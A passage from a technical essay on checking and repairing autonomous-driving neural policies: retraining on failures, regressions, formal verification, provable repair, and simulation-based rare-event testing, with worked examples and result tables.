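Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a more direct test on driving policies. They reconstructed 140 real street scenes in 3D and inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. They used 100 scenes for training, 20 for choosing between versions, and 20 for the final test. After each round of retraining, they measured how often the policy still failed at each level of difficulty and generated more training examples where it failed most. Every pedestrian scene had a control version with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

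The table gives closed-loop results over 163 pairs of test scenes for two policies, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, both built on vision-language models. A safe passage means the car got past the pedestrian's crossing point without an incident that ended the run.

| Policy and stage | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely | Control runs without incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 35.6% | 59.5% | 98.2% |
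| AutoVLA, after open-loop retraining | 74.9% | 22.7% | 91.4% |
| AutoVLA, after closed-loop retraining | 12.3% | 78.5% | 96.3% |
| ReCogDrive, original | 43.6% | 15.3% | 98.8% |
| ReCogDrive, after open-loop retraining | 9.8% | 42.9% | 100% |
| ReCogDrive, after closed-loop retraining | 4.9% | 85.9% | 100% |

The final versions applied what they had learned to new streets. But AutoVLA's intermediate result shows that a fix can improve open-loop scores and still make the driving worse. In the open-loop test, which replays recorded scenes, the first stage of retraining raised the share of scenes in which AutoVLA's plans avoided the pedestrian from 26.1% to 57.9%. When the same version controlled the simulated car, it hit pedestrians about twice as often as the original. Only retraining on situations that the policy had reached by its own driving reversed this increase.

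In the open-loop stage, Luo and colleagues also measured which part of the behavior had changed. AutoVLA's score for slowing down before it reached the parked vehicle rose from 0.100 to 0.575, while its score for braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.090 to 0.115. ReCogDrive showed a similar pattern. The policies had mostly learned to respond to the parked vehicle, which was present in every pedestrian scene and every control. They would probably improve much less when a pedestrian stepped out from somewhere else, although a person might well classify both cases as "pedestrian enters the road".

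Without the control scenes in its training data, ReCogDrive avoided more predicted collisions but was a worse policy overall. It avoided a predicted collision in 94.4% of the test scenes, compared with 75.1% for the version trained with the controls. It did so largely by braking everywhere, and its score for forward progress in the control scenes dropped from 0.669 to 0.224.

Retraining may also have made AutoVLA somewhat worse in ordinary scenes. The final version had an incident in six of the 163 control runs, compared with three for the original. If these differences are real, retraining prevented 19 failed passages per 100 hidden pedestrians and added nearly two incidents per 100 passages with no pedestrian. It would then reduce the total number of failures and incidents only if a pedestrian stepped out from behind more than about 9% of such parked vehicles, which seems far more often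 than happens on most streets. Three extra incidents could easily be chance, and hitting a pedestrian is worse than most other incidents. Still, the calculation shows why a very small loss in common situations can outweigh a large gain on a rare error.

Luo and colleagues then put ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original version passed safely in one of five trials, the version retrained open-loop in four, and the version retrained closed-loop in two. The closed-loop version had done better than the open-loop one in simulation, but five trials per version are too few to rank them.

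### Spread to unfamiliar scenes, and where it stops

Zhong and colleagues tested whether a correction carries over to different kinds of situations. They ran SimLingo, an end-to-end policy that drives from camera images, on simulated training routes, focusing on those where it drove badly. They collected about 51,000 examples from these runs and mixed them with the original training data to limit forgetting. They then evaluated the retrained policy on a separate benchmark with two groups of scenes, one of familiar types and one with unfamiliar objects and layouts.

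In the unfamiliar group, the failure rate fell from 45% to 34%. Some of the improvement came in scenes where a vehicle blocked the whole road, which did not occur in the training routes. In these scenes, SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed, while the retrained policy slowed and stopped. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the retrained policy had learned a general response to obstacles, which would mean the correction spread beyond its examples. In the familiar group, the failure rate barely changed, from 20.7% to 20.0%, and the overall driving score, which also reflects partial progress and traffic violations, fell from 82.6 to 80.2.

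The choice of training examples made a large difference. On another benchmark, SimLingo completed 67.3% of routes successfully. Training it only on what the expert did after taking over raised this to 68.0%, and adding corrected plans for the two seconds before a failure raised it to 73.5%. A more conventional version of DAgger with the widely used expert reached 66.7%, below the original 67.3%, so retraining on the policy's own failures does not always raise the success rate.

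Repeating the process brings smaller gains. AutoVLA's open-loop score in the hidden-pedestrian scenes rose by 26 percentage points in the first two rounds and by 6 in the next three, and its plans still led to a collision in 42% of scenes. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports similar limits for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system retrained in reconstructed scenes. Training it on its own errors a second time brought no gain distinguishable from chance. Over three training runs, the final policies caused 44 front collisions, and half of the remaining loss in score came from turns.

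In most of those collisions, the policy was ahead of the human driver (31 of the 35 for which the human's timing was known), typically by two seconds. The pace rule in the program that taught the policy may have contributed. If so, further rounds of training with that program would reinforce the error.

### When correcting one fault makes another worse

A correction that reduces a network's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on another. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) attributes this finding to Li and colleagues (2023), who named it after the game Whac-A-Mole. The risk arises when a repair covers only some of the shortcuts in the data, as almost any practical repair does.

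Retraining to reduce the loss can shift a policy from one shortcut to another. Imagine a policy that has learned to stop for school buses from two cues, yellow paint and children nearby. Retraining on yellow buses that require no stop makes the paint less useful, and training can recover the lost accuracy by giving more weight to the children. The policy then becomes more likely to pass a bus with its stop arm out and no child in view. A test with differently colored buses would still make the repair look successful. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, criticizes such tests because they show that a model avoids a known shortcut but not that it now uses the right features.

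Luo and colleagues measured a related trade-off in driving when they took the policies they had retrained on hidden pedestrians and trained them on stop signs. ReCogDrive's collision-free rate in the pedestrian scenes fell from 76.5% to 66.9% after two rounds, losing about a quarter of the original improvement, then recovered to 73.3% after four. If a developer had released the second-round version as a stop-sign update, the pedestrian error would have become more common again, and the release notes would not have explained why. A later update of this kind is one possible explanation for the return of Waymo's freeway errors in the autumn of 2026.

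Retraining on pedestrians first also seems to have made the stop-sign error harder to correct. After stop-sign training, ReCogDrive stopped before the line in 66.7% of test cases if it had started from the original policy, but in only 35.8% if it had started from the version already retrained on pedestrians. The corresponding rates for AutoVLA were 89.7% and 59.9%.

### What a held-out test can bound

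A held-out test can put an upper limit on how often a policy fails in the mix of scenes it samples. In the closed-loop pedestrian test, ReCogDrive's final version hit the pedestrian in about eight of 163 scenes. If those scenes were independent, the failure rate for that mix would be below roughly 9%, with 95% confidence. But the scenes come from at most 20 streets, so they aren't fully independent and the actual limit is higher.

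The road has a different mix. Let $Q(s)$ be the share of test scenes of kind $s$ and $P(s)$ its share among real encounters of the same type. If no kind of scene is more than $c$ times as common on the road as in the test, so that $P(s) \le c\,Q(s)$ for every $s$, then

$$\sum_s P(s)\, f(s) \;\le\; c \sum_s Q(s)\, f(s).$$

Luo and colleagues built their test set with equal numbers of scenes in four ranges of warning time, between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds. If three quarters of real encounters fell into one of those ranges, and the scenes within each range were otherwise typical, $c$ would be 3 and the limit would rise from 9% to 27%. For scenes with two pedestrians, or with a child who appears with only 0.9 seconds of warning, $Q(s)$ is zero, so no value of $c$ is large enough and the test gives no bound.

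These are also rates per encounter. A developer needs to know how often such encounters occur on the road to convert them into the target mode's remaining rate per mile, $(1-r)\,T$ in the earlier formula. Control scenes can likewise rule out regressions, but only fairly common ones. ReCogDrive's 163 control runs without an incident are consistent with a true rate of nearly 2% per run, which would be intolerable in a taxi. A test bounds the rate of related failure modes only if it includes them.

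What counts as a "similar" error therefore depends on how the developer splits the failures between retraining and testing. Tanno and colleagues drew both sets from one pool of errors, Luo and colleagues moved the same staged event to new streets, and Zhong and colleagues added obstacles that the training routes lacked. For Waymo's school-bus error, holding back a random half of the Austin incidents would test the fix on much the same streets and buses. Holding back every incident in which the car approached from a side street would be a harder test, because it would show whether the correction also worked in a layout that the repair never used. In either case, Waymo would have to choose the version to release before testing on the held-back incidents, because choosing the version that did best on them would make its remaining failure rate look lower than it is.

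## What can be proved about situations close to the corrected one?

For a small network, a developer can prove that a repair works for every input in a chosen set, including inputs that no held-out test has sampled. But researchers have mostly proved such statements for controllers with a handful of inputs, and proving them for a policy that drives from real camera images is much harder. A proof puts an upper limit on the failure rate only if the developer knows how often the inputs encountered while driving fall inside the chosen set.

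### What a formal guarantee states

A formal guarantee on a network $N$ has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad N(x) \in Y,$$

where $X$ is a defined set of inputs and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a statement. It either proves it, finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$) or gives up.

Imagine a tiny network that sets a car's brakes from one input $x$, the speed at which the car is approaching an obstacle, in tens of meters per second. It has a single hidden layer with two neurons of the common ReLU type, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

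$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Braking force $y$ rises with speed up to 10 m/s and stays at 1, full force, above that. Suppose the developer wants at least half force at every speed from 10 to 30 m/s. With speed measured in units of 10 m/s, $X$ is the interval from 1 to 3, and the condition is $y \ge 0.5$. It holds because $y = 1$ throughout the interval.

A simple verifier computes the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 1 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 2, so $y$ must lie between $1 - 2 = -1$ and $3 - 0 = 3$. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the condition, because the calculation doesn't account for both neurons responding to the same speed. If the verifier splits the interval into four pieces of width 0.5, the lower bound on $y$ rises to 0.5 in each piece and the proof succeeds.

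Splitting takes much more computing time as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each input's range into four produces 16 pieces with two inputs and about a million with ten. Modern verifiers calculate tighter ranges and use better-chosen splits, but more precision still requires more computing time.

### Repairing a network with a linear program

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a method that repairs a network and proves the repair at the same time. This is difficult in a ReLU network because each weight affects both which neurons are active and how strongly they respond. A small change in a weight can switch a neuron on or off, so the output does not change in proportion to the weight.

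The repair method uses two copies of the network. One copy keeps its original weights and only determines which neurons are active for a given input. The other copy computes the output using that pattern, and the repair changes only this copy. For any fixed input, the output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, so a requirement such as "the output here must be at most 0.8" becomes a linear inequality in the changes to those weights. Linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a quantity under such inequalities, then finds the smallest change to that layer that meets every requirement or proves that no such change exists.

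Apart from its sign, the braking network above behaves like the one in their worked example. Suppose passengers complain about harsh braking, and the developer wants a force between 0.4 and 0.8 at every speed from 5 to 15 m/s. The original network gives 0.5 at 5 m/s and 1 from 10 m/s upwards. Its output follows one straight line from 5 to 10 m/s and another from 10 to 15 m/s, so if the force is within the range at 5, 10 and 15 m/s, it is within the range at every speed in between. If the weight on the first neuron changes by $\Delta$, the force becomes $0.5 + 0.5\Delta$ at 5 m/s and $1 + \Delta$ at 10 m/s. The force must be at least 0.4 at 5 m/s and at most 0.8 at 10 m/s, so $\Delta$ has to be $-0.2$. The force at 15 m/s is then 0.7, which is also within the range.

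The repair is proven, but it has broken the earlier requirement. Above 10 m/s the force is now $1 - 0.2x$, which falls below half force at speeds over 25 m/s and reaches 0.4 at 30 m/s. The linear program found the smallest change to the weights, but even a small change can alter the output a lot far from the repaired interval. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes the same objection to minimal repairs, and its method also minimizes the loss on the original training data. The developer could have avoided the regression by including the old requirement in the linear program. The program would then have made two further changes of 0.05, and braking would have stayed at half force or more up to 30 m/s.

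Sotoudeh and Thakur repair either points or regions. A point repair guarantees the output for a finite list of inputs and works with almost any type of neuron, but it gives no guarantee for the inputs in between. A region repair covers infinitely many inputs, as in the braking example, by checking the corners of every piece of the region on which the network is linear. The number of pieces grows roughly as $m^n$ for a network with $m$ neurons and a region with $n$ dimensions, so they repaired only lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

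### What three provable repairs achieved

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three networks. Efficacy, the share of the repair set that the repaired network gets right, was 100% each time, as the proof guarantees. The table shows the largest repair of each network.

| Network | What the guarantee covers | Similar inputs outside the repair | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier | 752 photographs that such networks often get wrong | Not measured | 5.3 percentage points |
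| Digit classifier | Every image on 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy version of it | Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 65.5% | 5.9 percentage points |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Every point on 10 two-dimensional slices | 94.7% of 5,466 known violations corrected | None in 5,466 points |

The photo classifier originally recognized 18.6% of the 752 photographs. Seven of its ten layers allowed a complete repair, two provably did not, and the method ran out of time on the remaining one. The table gives the drawdown for the layer where it was lowest. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked that layer using the same 500 or so ordinary photographs on which they measured the drawdown, so new photographs would probably show a slightly larger loss. Fine-tuning the whole network on the 752 photographs caused a larger drawdown, 13.4 or 15.4 points depending on the settings.

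On the digits, the proof did not help the correction generalize beyond the repaired lines, where about a third of foggy digits were still misclassified. Ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings got 79.5% of these digits right with a drawdown of only 3.2 points, but with other settings its drawdown was 31.4 points. The provable method gave more predictable results and guaranteed correct answers on the lines, but a developer who cared mostly about unseen foggy digits would have done better with the good fine-tuning run.

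The aircraft network advises a pilot which way to turn, based on five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The safety property covers a five-dimensional region. The guarantee covers two-dimensional slices of that region, which contain infinitely many situations but take up none of its volume, just as a line has no area. Off the slices, 290 of the 5,466 known violations remained after the repair. Fine-tuning left fewer, 216, but it caused 650 errors at points that the original network had handled correctly.

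### When fixing one property breaks another

Reachability analysis computes every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) uses it to guide retraining. The method computes every output that breaks a safety property and traces these outputs back to the exact set of inputs that cause them. It then retrains the network on the corners of that set and repeats the analysis. It stops only when no unsafe inputs remain for any listed property and performance is still above a threshold.

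In one test, Yang and colleagues repaired controllers for a simulated rocket that lands on a moving barge. Each controller had nine inputs and 100 neurons. Two safety properties required it to counteract a tilt, one for tilts to the right and one for tilts to the left. The researchers repaired three unsafe controllers five times each. All 15 runs produced a controller that provably satisfied both properties, and each run took between five and 44 minutes. Average reward, which measures how well the rocket lands, improved in 11 runs and fell in four, by 16.5% in the worst case.

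Repairing one property occasionally caused new violations of the other. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because the two properties apply to neighboring inputs but demand different actions, so a correction for one easily changes the network's behavior on inputs covered by the other. They saw no such side effect when they repaired 11 aircraft networks, whose properties covered inputs that were far apart. If their explanation is right, a patch is most likely to cause new errors where a small difference in the situation should change the response, such as whether a school bus's stop arm is out or folded.

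The final controllers had no such violations because both properties were on the list and the method kept retraining until both held. Without the left-tilt property, a run could have fixed the right-tilt error but introduced a left-tilt one. Both properties restrict only what the controller does at a single moment while the rocket is tilted, so they do not guarantee a safe landing. The analysis also needs finite ranges, so for inputs without natural limits Yang and colleagues used the range of states that the original controller had explored in training. The proof does not cover unusual states outside that range.

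### Protecting situations that already work

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) proves statements about whole trajectories. It divides the possible starting states into small regions and uses a verifier to find those from which the controller always completes its task. The repair algorithm then makes random changes to the controller's weights, keeping those that help in failing regions and rejecting any that make a sampled state in a protected region fail. At the end, the verifier checks every region again.

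The tests used a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay within a certain distance range of a pipe for 30 seconds, and Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car must build up enough speed to leave a valley. The table shows how many regions fell into each category.

| Task and stage | Verified | No failure in 100 samples, but unverified | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before | 141 | 963 | 896 |
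| Underwater vehicle, after | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |
| Mountain Car, before | 366 | 11 | 523 |
| Mountain Car, after | 469 | 21 | 410 |

Lu and colleagues report that they repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for Mountain Car, counting a region as repaired if the controller succeeded from all 100 starting states sampled in it. The verified share of all starting regions rose much less, from 7% to 9% for the vehicle and from 41% to 52% for Mountain Car. An unverified region may still be safe, since the verifier can fail to prove that a safe region is safe. But success from the sampled states is weaker evidence than success from new ones would be, because the algorithm draws the samples before the repair and then adjusts the weights until the controller succeeds from them.

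With the protection, none of the verified regions lost its proof. When Lu and colleagues removed it, nine of the vehicle's 141 verified regions and 29 of Mountain Car's 366 no longer passed verification. But in Mountain Car, the method repaired fewer failing regions with the protection than without it, 123 compared with 189.

A developer may also discover a new hazard while the controller stays the same. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) handles this by repairing part of the safety proof, called a barrier certificate. This is a function that marks a boundary between safe and unsafe states that the controlled system never crosses. When someone adds an unsafe area, the method draws a box around it and adapts an existing certificate to that box. It checks a grid of states and uses a limit on how fast the function can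 change to cover the gaps between them. With 100 grid values per dimension, a system with four state variables needs up to 100 million points, so the method suits low-dimensional states and not images.

### Why camera images are harder

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that controllers with a small number of estimated quantities as input usually have only a few simple layers, which makes them relatively easy to verify. With camera images, even defining the set of inputs is difficult. Verifiers commonly use the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. Rain changes many pixels by a lot, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be large for the set to include the same scene in rain. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the set also includes a plain gray image, because every pixel can reach 0.5. No policy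 can recognize a school bus in one, so the guarantee would be false. With a small $\varepsilon$, the guarantee may be true and provable, but the set no longer includes the scene in rain.

Describing the change directly works better. Each line in the digit experiment contains the same image at every strength of one fog pattern. But images with a different fog pattern lie off the line, and the network still misread many of them.

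The condition is also hard to write for camera images, which *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives as a reason why vision-based controllers are still difficult to verify. For the aircraft network, "the other aircraft is less than 1,800 feet away" is a limit on one input. Because "the school bus ahead has its stop arm out" doesn't correspond to limits on particular pixels, a developer would need an exact rule for which images show an extended stop arm. If such a rule existed, much of the network would be unnecessary.

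Closed-loop driving adds a further problem because a verifier has to carry the range of possible states forward from step to step, and any overestimate of that range at one step enlarges the starting range for the next. If overestimation widened the range by 10% per step, the range would be 117 times as wide after 50 steps and would probably include a collision even if the real car always stopped in time.

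In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) verified image-based controllers in closed loop, including one that brakes behind another vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. No formula gives the camera image for a physical state, so they trained a second network to generate the image and used it in place of the camera. The verifier could then follow every state in a starting region through the generated image, the controller's action and the resulting motion. It labeled each region safe, unsafe or unknown.

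Geng and colleagues split regions along whichever dimension most affected the controller's actions. In a task where the controller balances a pole on a cart, this left 8.18% of starting states unknown, compared with 21.88% when the verifier halved every dimension. Most of the remaining looseness came from the images.

This is real progress, but the proof applies only to generated images. Geng and colleagues trained the generator so that the controller would respond to these images, on average, as it does to real ones, but its responses could still differ greatly in a particular state. The generator also produces one image per physical state, so if the state contains only positions and speeds, the proof does not cover a wet lens or a bus with unusual markings.

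### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier keeps its answer when the pixels of one image change slightly. The organizers allow at most six hours for each set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

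The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, can process convolutional networks and transformers, the main types of network used for images, so verifiers are no longer limited to toy architectures. But accepting a network is easier than proving something useful about it. A proof that one image of a bus keeps its label under slight pixel changes provides very little evidence about how the network will label a different bus.

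Rounding causes a smaller mismatch between the proof and the running network. Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, while a computer rounds at every step, so an output very close to the limit can fall on different sides of it in the two cases. The 2026 organizers tightened their rules for such borderline counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules do not remove the problem. A developer can avoid most of the problem by proving the condition with some margin.

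### From a proven region to a failure rate

A proof shows that failures do not happen in a region $A$, and the residual failure rate depends on how often driving falls inside $A$. Let $P(A)$ be the share of relevant encounters that fall in the region. Let $b$ be an upper limit on the probability of failure outside it. Let $m$ be an upper limit on the probability of failure inside it despite the proof, for instance because the real camera behaves differently from the modeled one. Then the probability of failure per encounter satisfies

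$$p \;\le\; P(A)\,m + \bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr)\,b.$$

If the developer has no evidence about situations outside $A$, then $b$ is 1, and the proof can show at best that the failure rate is no more than $1 - P(A)$.

The underwater vehicle shows how much the limit on failure probability depends on $b$. Suppose all 2,000 starting regions are equally likely and the simulation is exact, so $m$ is zero. The 173 verified regions make up 8.65% of the total, so the proof alone limits the failure probability to about 91%, compared with 93% before the repair.

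The samples give a much lower limit on the failure rate. If a controller succeeds from 100 random starting states in a region, its failure rate there is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Assuming 3% in the 1,661 regions without an observed failure and 100% in the 166 others gives an overall limit of about 11%, down from 46% before the repair. Nearly all of this improvement comes from sampling, and the 3% is probably optimistic because the repair used the same samples.

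These figures also assume that all regions are equally likely, but the limit depends on the operational profile, which is how often missions start in each region. The 166 failing regions make up only 8% of the starting area, but if the vehicle began 40% of its missions there, the limit would be above 40%.

For encounters with stopped school buses, suppose a developer had a proof that covered 99% of them, with $m$ at 0.1% and $b$ at 5%. The limit would be about 1.5 failures per 1,000 encounters, and two thirds of it would come from possible differences between the model and the real car. Extending the proof to the last 1% of encounters would then help less than checking the model against real cameras. (All three inputs are invented.)

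If $A$ is the set of images that differ from one recorded image only by small pixel changes, $P(A)$ is practically zero, because the fleet will almost never record an image in $A$ again. Even two frames of the same bus, taken a second apart from a moving car, differ by more than a small $\varepsilon$ in many pixels. Proving that the patched policy is safe on every image in $A$ therefore barely changes the limit on the failure rate.

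An alternative is to start from an output and find all the inputs that produce it. Exact methods for this scale poorly, so *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) instead uses sampling to find regions of such inputs with a stated level of confidence. A developer could then estimate how often the inputs encountered in driving fall in regions that lead to a wrong action. The inputs would still have to be described in terms whose frequencies can be estimated from driving data, such as distances and speeds.

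A proof rules out every violation of the stated condition inside the region it covers, whether the cause is the target mode, a related mode or a regression. Suppose Waymo could prove that a stopped car stays stopped whenever its planner receives the message "stop arm extended", whatever the other inputs are. If the other inputs included answers from remote staff, the proof would cover both the priority error of autumn 2025 and the wrong answer of January 2026. It would not cover a stop arm that the perception system missed.

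Such a proof would also apply only to one set of weights, and any retraining could invalidate it, so a developer would have to repeat the verification after every patch. In Mountain Car, the verifier took about 33 minutes per region for a controller with 32 hidden neurons, or 20 days of processor time for all 900 regions.

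## What can simulation show about the failures around a fix?

Simulation can show which variations of a failed scene a patched policy now handles and which it newly gets wrong. It can test complete driving systems that are far too large for current proof methods, and it can also produce a failure rate if the scenes are suitably weighted. That rate applies to real driving only if the simulator matches real conditions closely and the developer knows how often each situation occurs on the road.

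### Running both versions on the same variations

Developers usually test a patch by rebuilding a recorded failure in a simulator. They first run the old version, which should fail again. If it doesn't, the rebuilt scene probably lacks whatever caused the error, and a success by the new version is little evidence that the patch works. They then vary the position of the bus, the speed of the approaching car, when the stop arm extends, and the amount of glare. Trying every combination of five values for each of four parameters takes 625 runs. With ten parameters it would take nearly 10 million, so testing random combinations is more practical.

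Both versions then drive through the same variations. The table shows invented results for 10,000 of them.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,380 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 560 | 40 |

Failures fell by 90%, from 600 to 60. Twenty of the new version's failures, or a third, were regressions, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a weaker patch fixes 35 of the old version's 600 failures and introduces five new ones. If each version had driven through its own random set of scenes, a difference of 30 failures could easily be chance, because its standard error would be about 33. On identical scenes, 35 fixes and only five new failures are very unlikely to be chance.

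This comparison requires a simulator that gives the same result whenever the same version drives through the same variation. Otherwise, an apparent regression may only reflect the timing of messages inside the software. To avoid this problem when testing openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) forced its control components to run in a fixed order. Their paper, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also warns that repeated testing on a small, fixed set of scenes leads to overfitting, so the final count needs new variations.

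### Searching for failures

Random variations rarely expose a failure that happens once in a million runs. Adaptive stress testing searches for such failures directly. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and tries to make the system fail. If $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$ and $x_t$ is the disturbance, the algorithm looks for the sequence that maximizes

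$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

The algorithm receives a large reward for a failure. If a run ends safely, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the system avoided the failure. It also loses some reward for each unlikely disturbance, so the search tends towards plausible failures. These are more useful to engineers than absurd ones, such as a crash in which an oncoming driver swerves into the car at the last moment, which almost no car could avoid. *Adaptive Stress Testing* concerned aircraft, but *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crosswalk.

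The number of failures such a search finds depends partly on how many iterations it runs, so it is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft that carried a prototype collision-avoidance system, with 2,000 iterations per encounter, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. More iterations might have raised that number without any change to the aircraft. In the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Under ordinary random sampling, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, roughly a thousandth of the 18% that the search found.

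The search also tends to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly, along with some that no system could have avoided, according to Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. If one search finds 50 failures before a patch and another finds 30 after it, the second may just have kept returning to fewer kinds of failure.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential form of the search, which is more useful for patches. It runs the old and new versions in parallel simulations and rewards the search algorithm when the new version fails and the old one does not. Both simulations use the same random numbers, so the disturbances are the same until the two versions start to behave differently. This search can find regressions that random variations would almost never reach, but the developer still doesn't know how often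 they would occur.

### How many runs a rate requires

To estimate a rate by plain sampling, a developer draws scenes with the frequencies they are assumed to have in real driving and counts the share that fail. If the failure probability is $p$, then $N$ runs produce about $pN$ failures, and chance typically shifts that count by $\sqrt{pN}$. The relative error is therefore about $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{pN}$, which gives

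$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes $1/(10^{-6} \times 0.01)$, or 100 million, runs. At ten seconds each, these runs add up to about 32 years of simulated driving.

Even this may not be enough to compare two versions. The hypothetical patch in the opening section cut total failures by 13%. If a developer estimated each version's rate separately with 100 million runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 14% of the old rate, slightly more than the improvement.

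Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. (RADIUM also favored dangerous scenes, but to collect failures for a repair.) Let $P(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in real driving and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the policy fails in that scene and 0 otherwise. After $n$ runs drawn from $q$, the estimate is

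$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The weight $w$ corrects for the distortion. If a scene is 100 times as common in the test as on the road, a failure in it counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every scene in which the policy can fail has some chance of appearing in the test.

Suppose a parked truck partly hides the school bus in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the developer raises that share to half in simulation. Of 1,000 runs, 500 then have a hidden bus. The patched policy fails in 50 of those and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or one failure per 10,000 encounters. The raw failure rate in the simulation is 5%. Sampling encounters at their natural frequency would need more than 500,000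 runs for the same precision.

But each clear-view run has a weight of almost 2, so a single failure among them would have added 0.002 to the estimate and made it 21 times as high. With 95% confidence, 500 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate in clear view is below about 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimate. If the patch had also introduced an error in one of every 10,000 clear-view encounters, the true failure rate would be about twice the estimate, and there would have been a 95% chance that the error appeared in none of the 500 runs. A test that concentrates on the corrected error is therefore weak evidence about regressions in ordinary driving.

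### Rare-event tests of whole driving systems

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied importance sampling to an end-to-end highway policy. They simulated six vehicles on about two kilometers of Interstate 80 in California. The tested policy drove one using rendered camera images and laser measurements, and networks trained to imitate drivers recorded on that road drove the other five. The researchers counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision (how long until two vehicles would hit each other if they continued as they were) fell below a small threshold.

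To choose $q$, they ran a batch of scenes, shifted the sampling towards the most dangerous 1%, and repeated this 20 times. In the resulting test, the car was boxed in and the vehicles behind it were about 20% faster. This test produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table compares estimates from 50,000 runs of each method, with standard errors.

| Time-to-collision threshold | Importance sampling, events per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling, events per 100,000 runs |
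|---|---|---|
| 0.22 seconds | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 seconds | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 seconds | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 seconds | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

Importance sampling had the smaller standard error at the three lower thresholds. Its estimates were lower at every threshold, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, but a sampler that rarely reaches one dangerous group of scenes usually gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error too small to reveal the problem. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) presents a newer method that chooses each disturbance based on the current state of the simulation. In its tests, the method had less than 10% bias and at most half the variance of the methods it was compared with.

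Norden and colleagues tested openpilot in CARLA with a different technique, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one run in ten comes fairly close to a collision, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for four stages, the final probability is one in 10,000. At each stage, the method discards the safest runs and creates new ones from the dangerous runs that remain. The researchers then trained a generator on the failures the method had found, which reduced the variance of the estimate to about a hundredth of what plain sampling gives.

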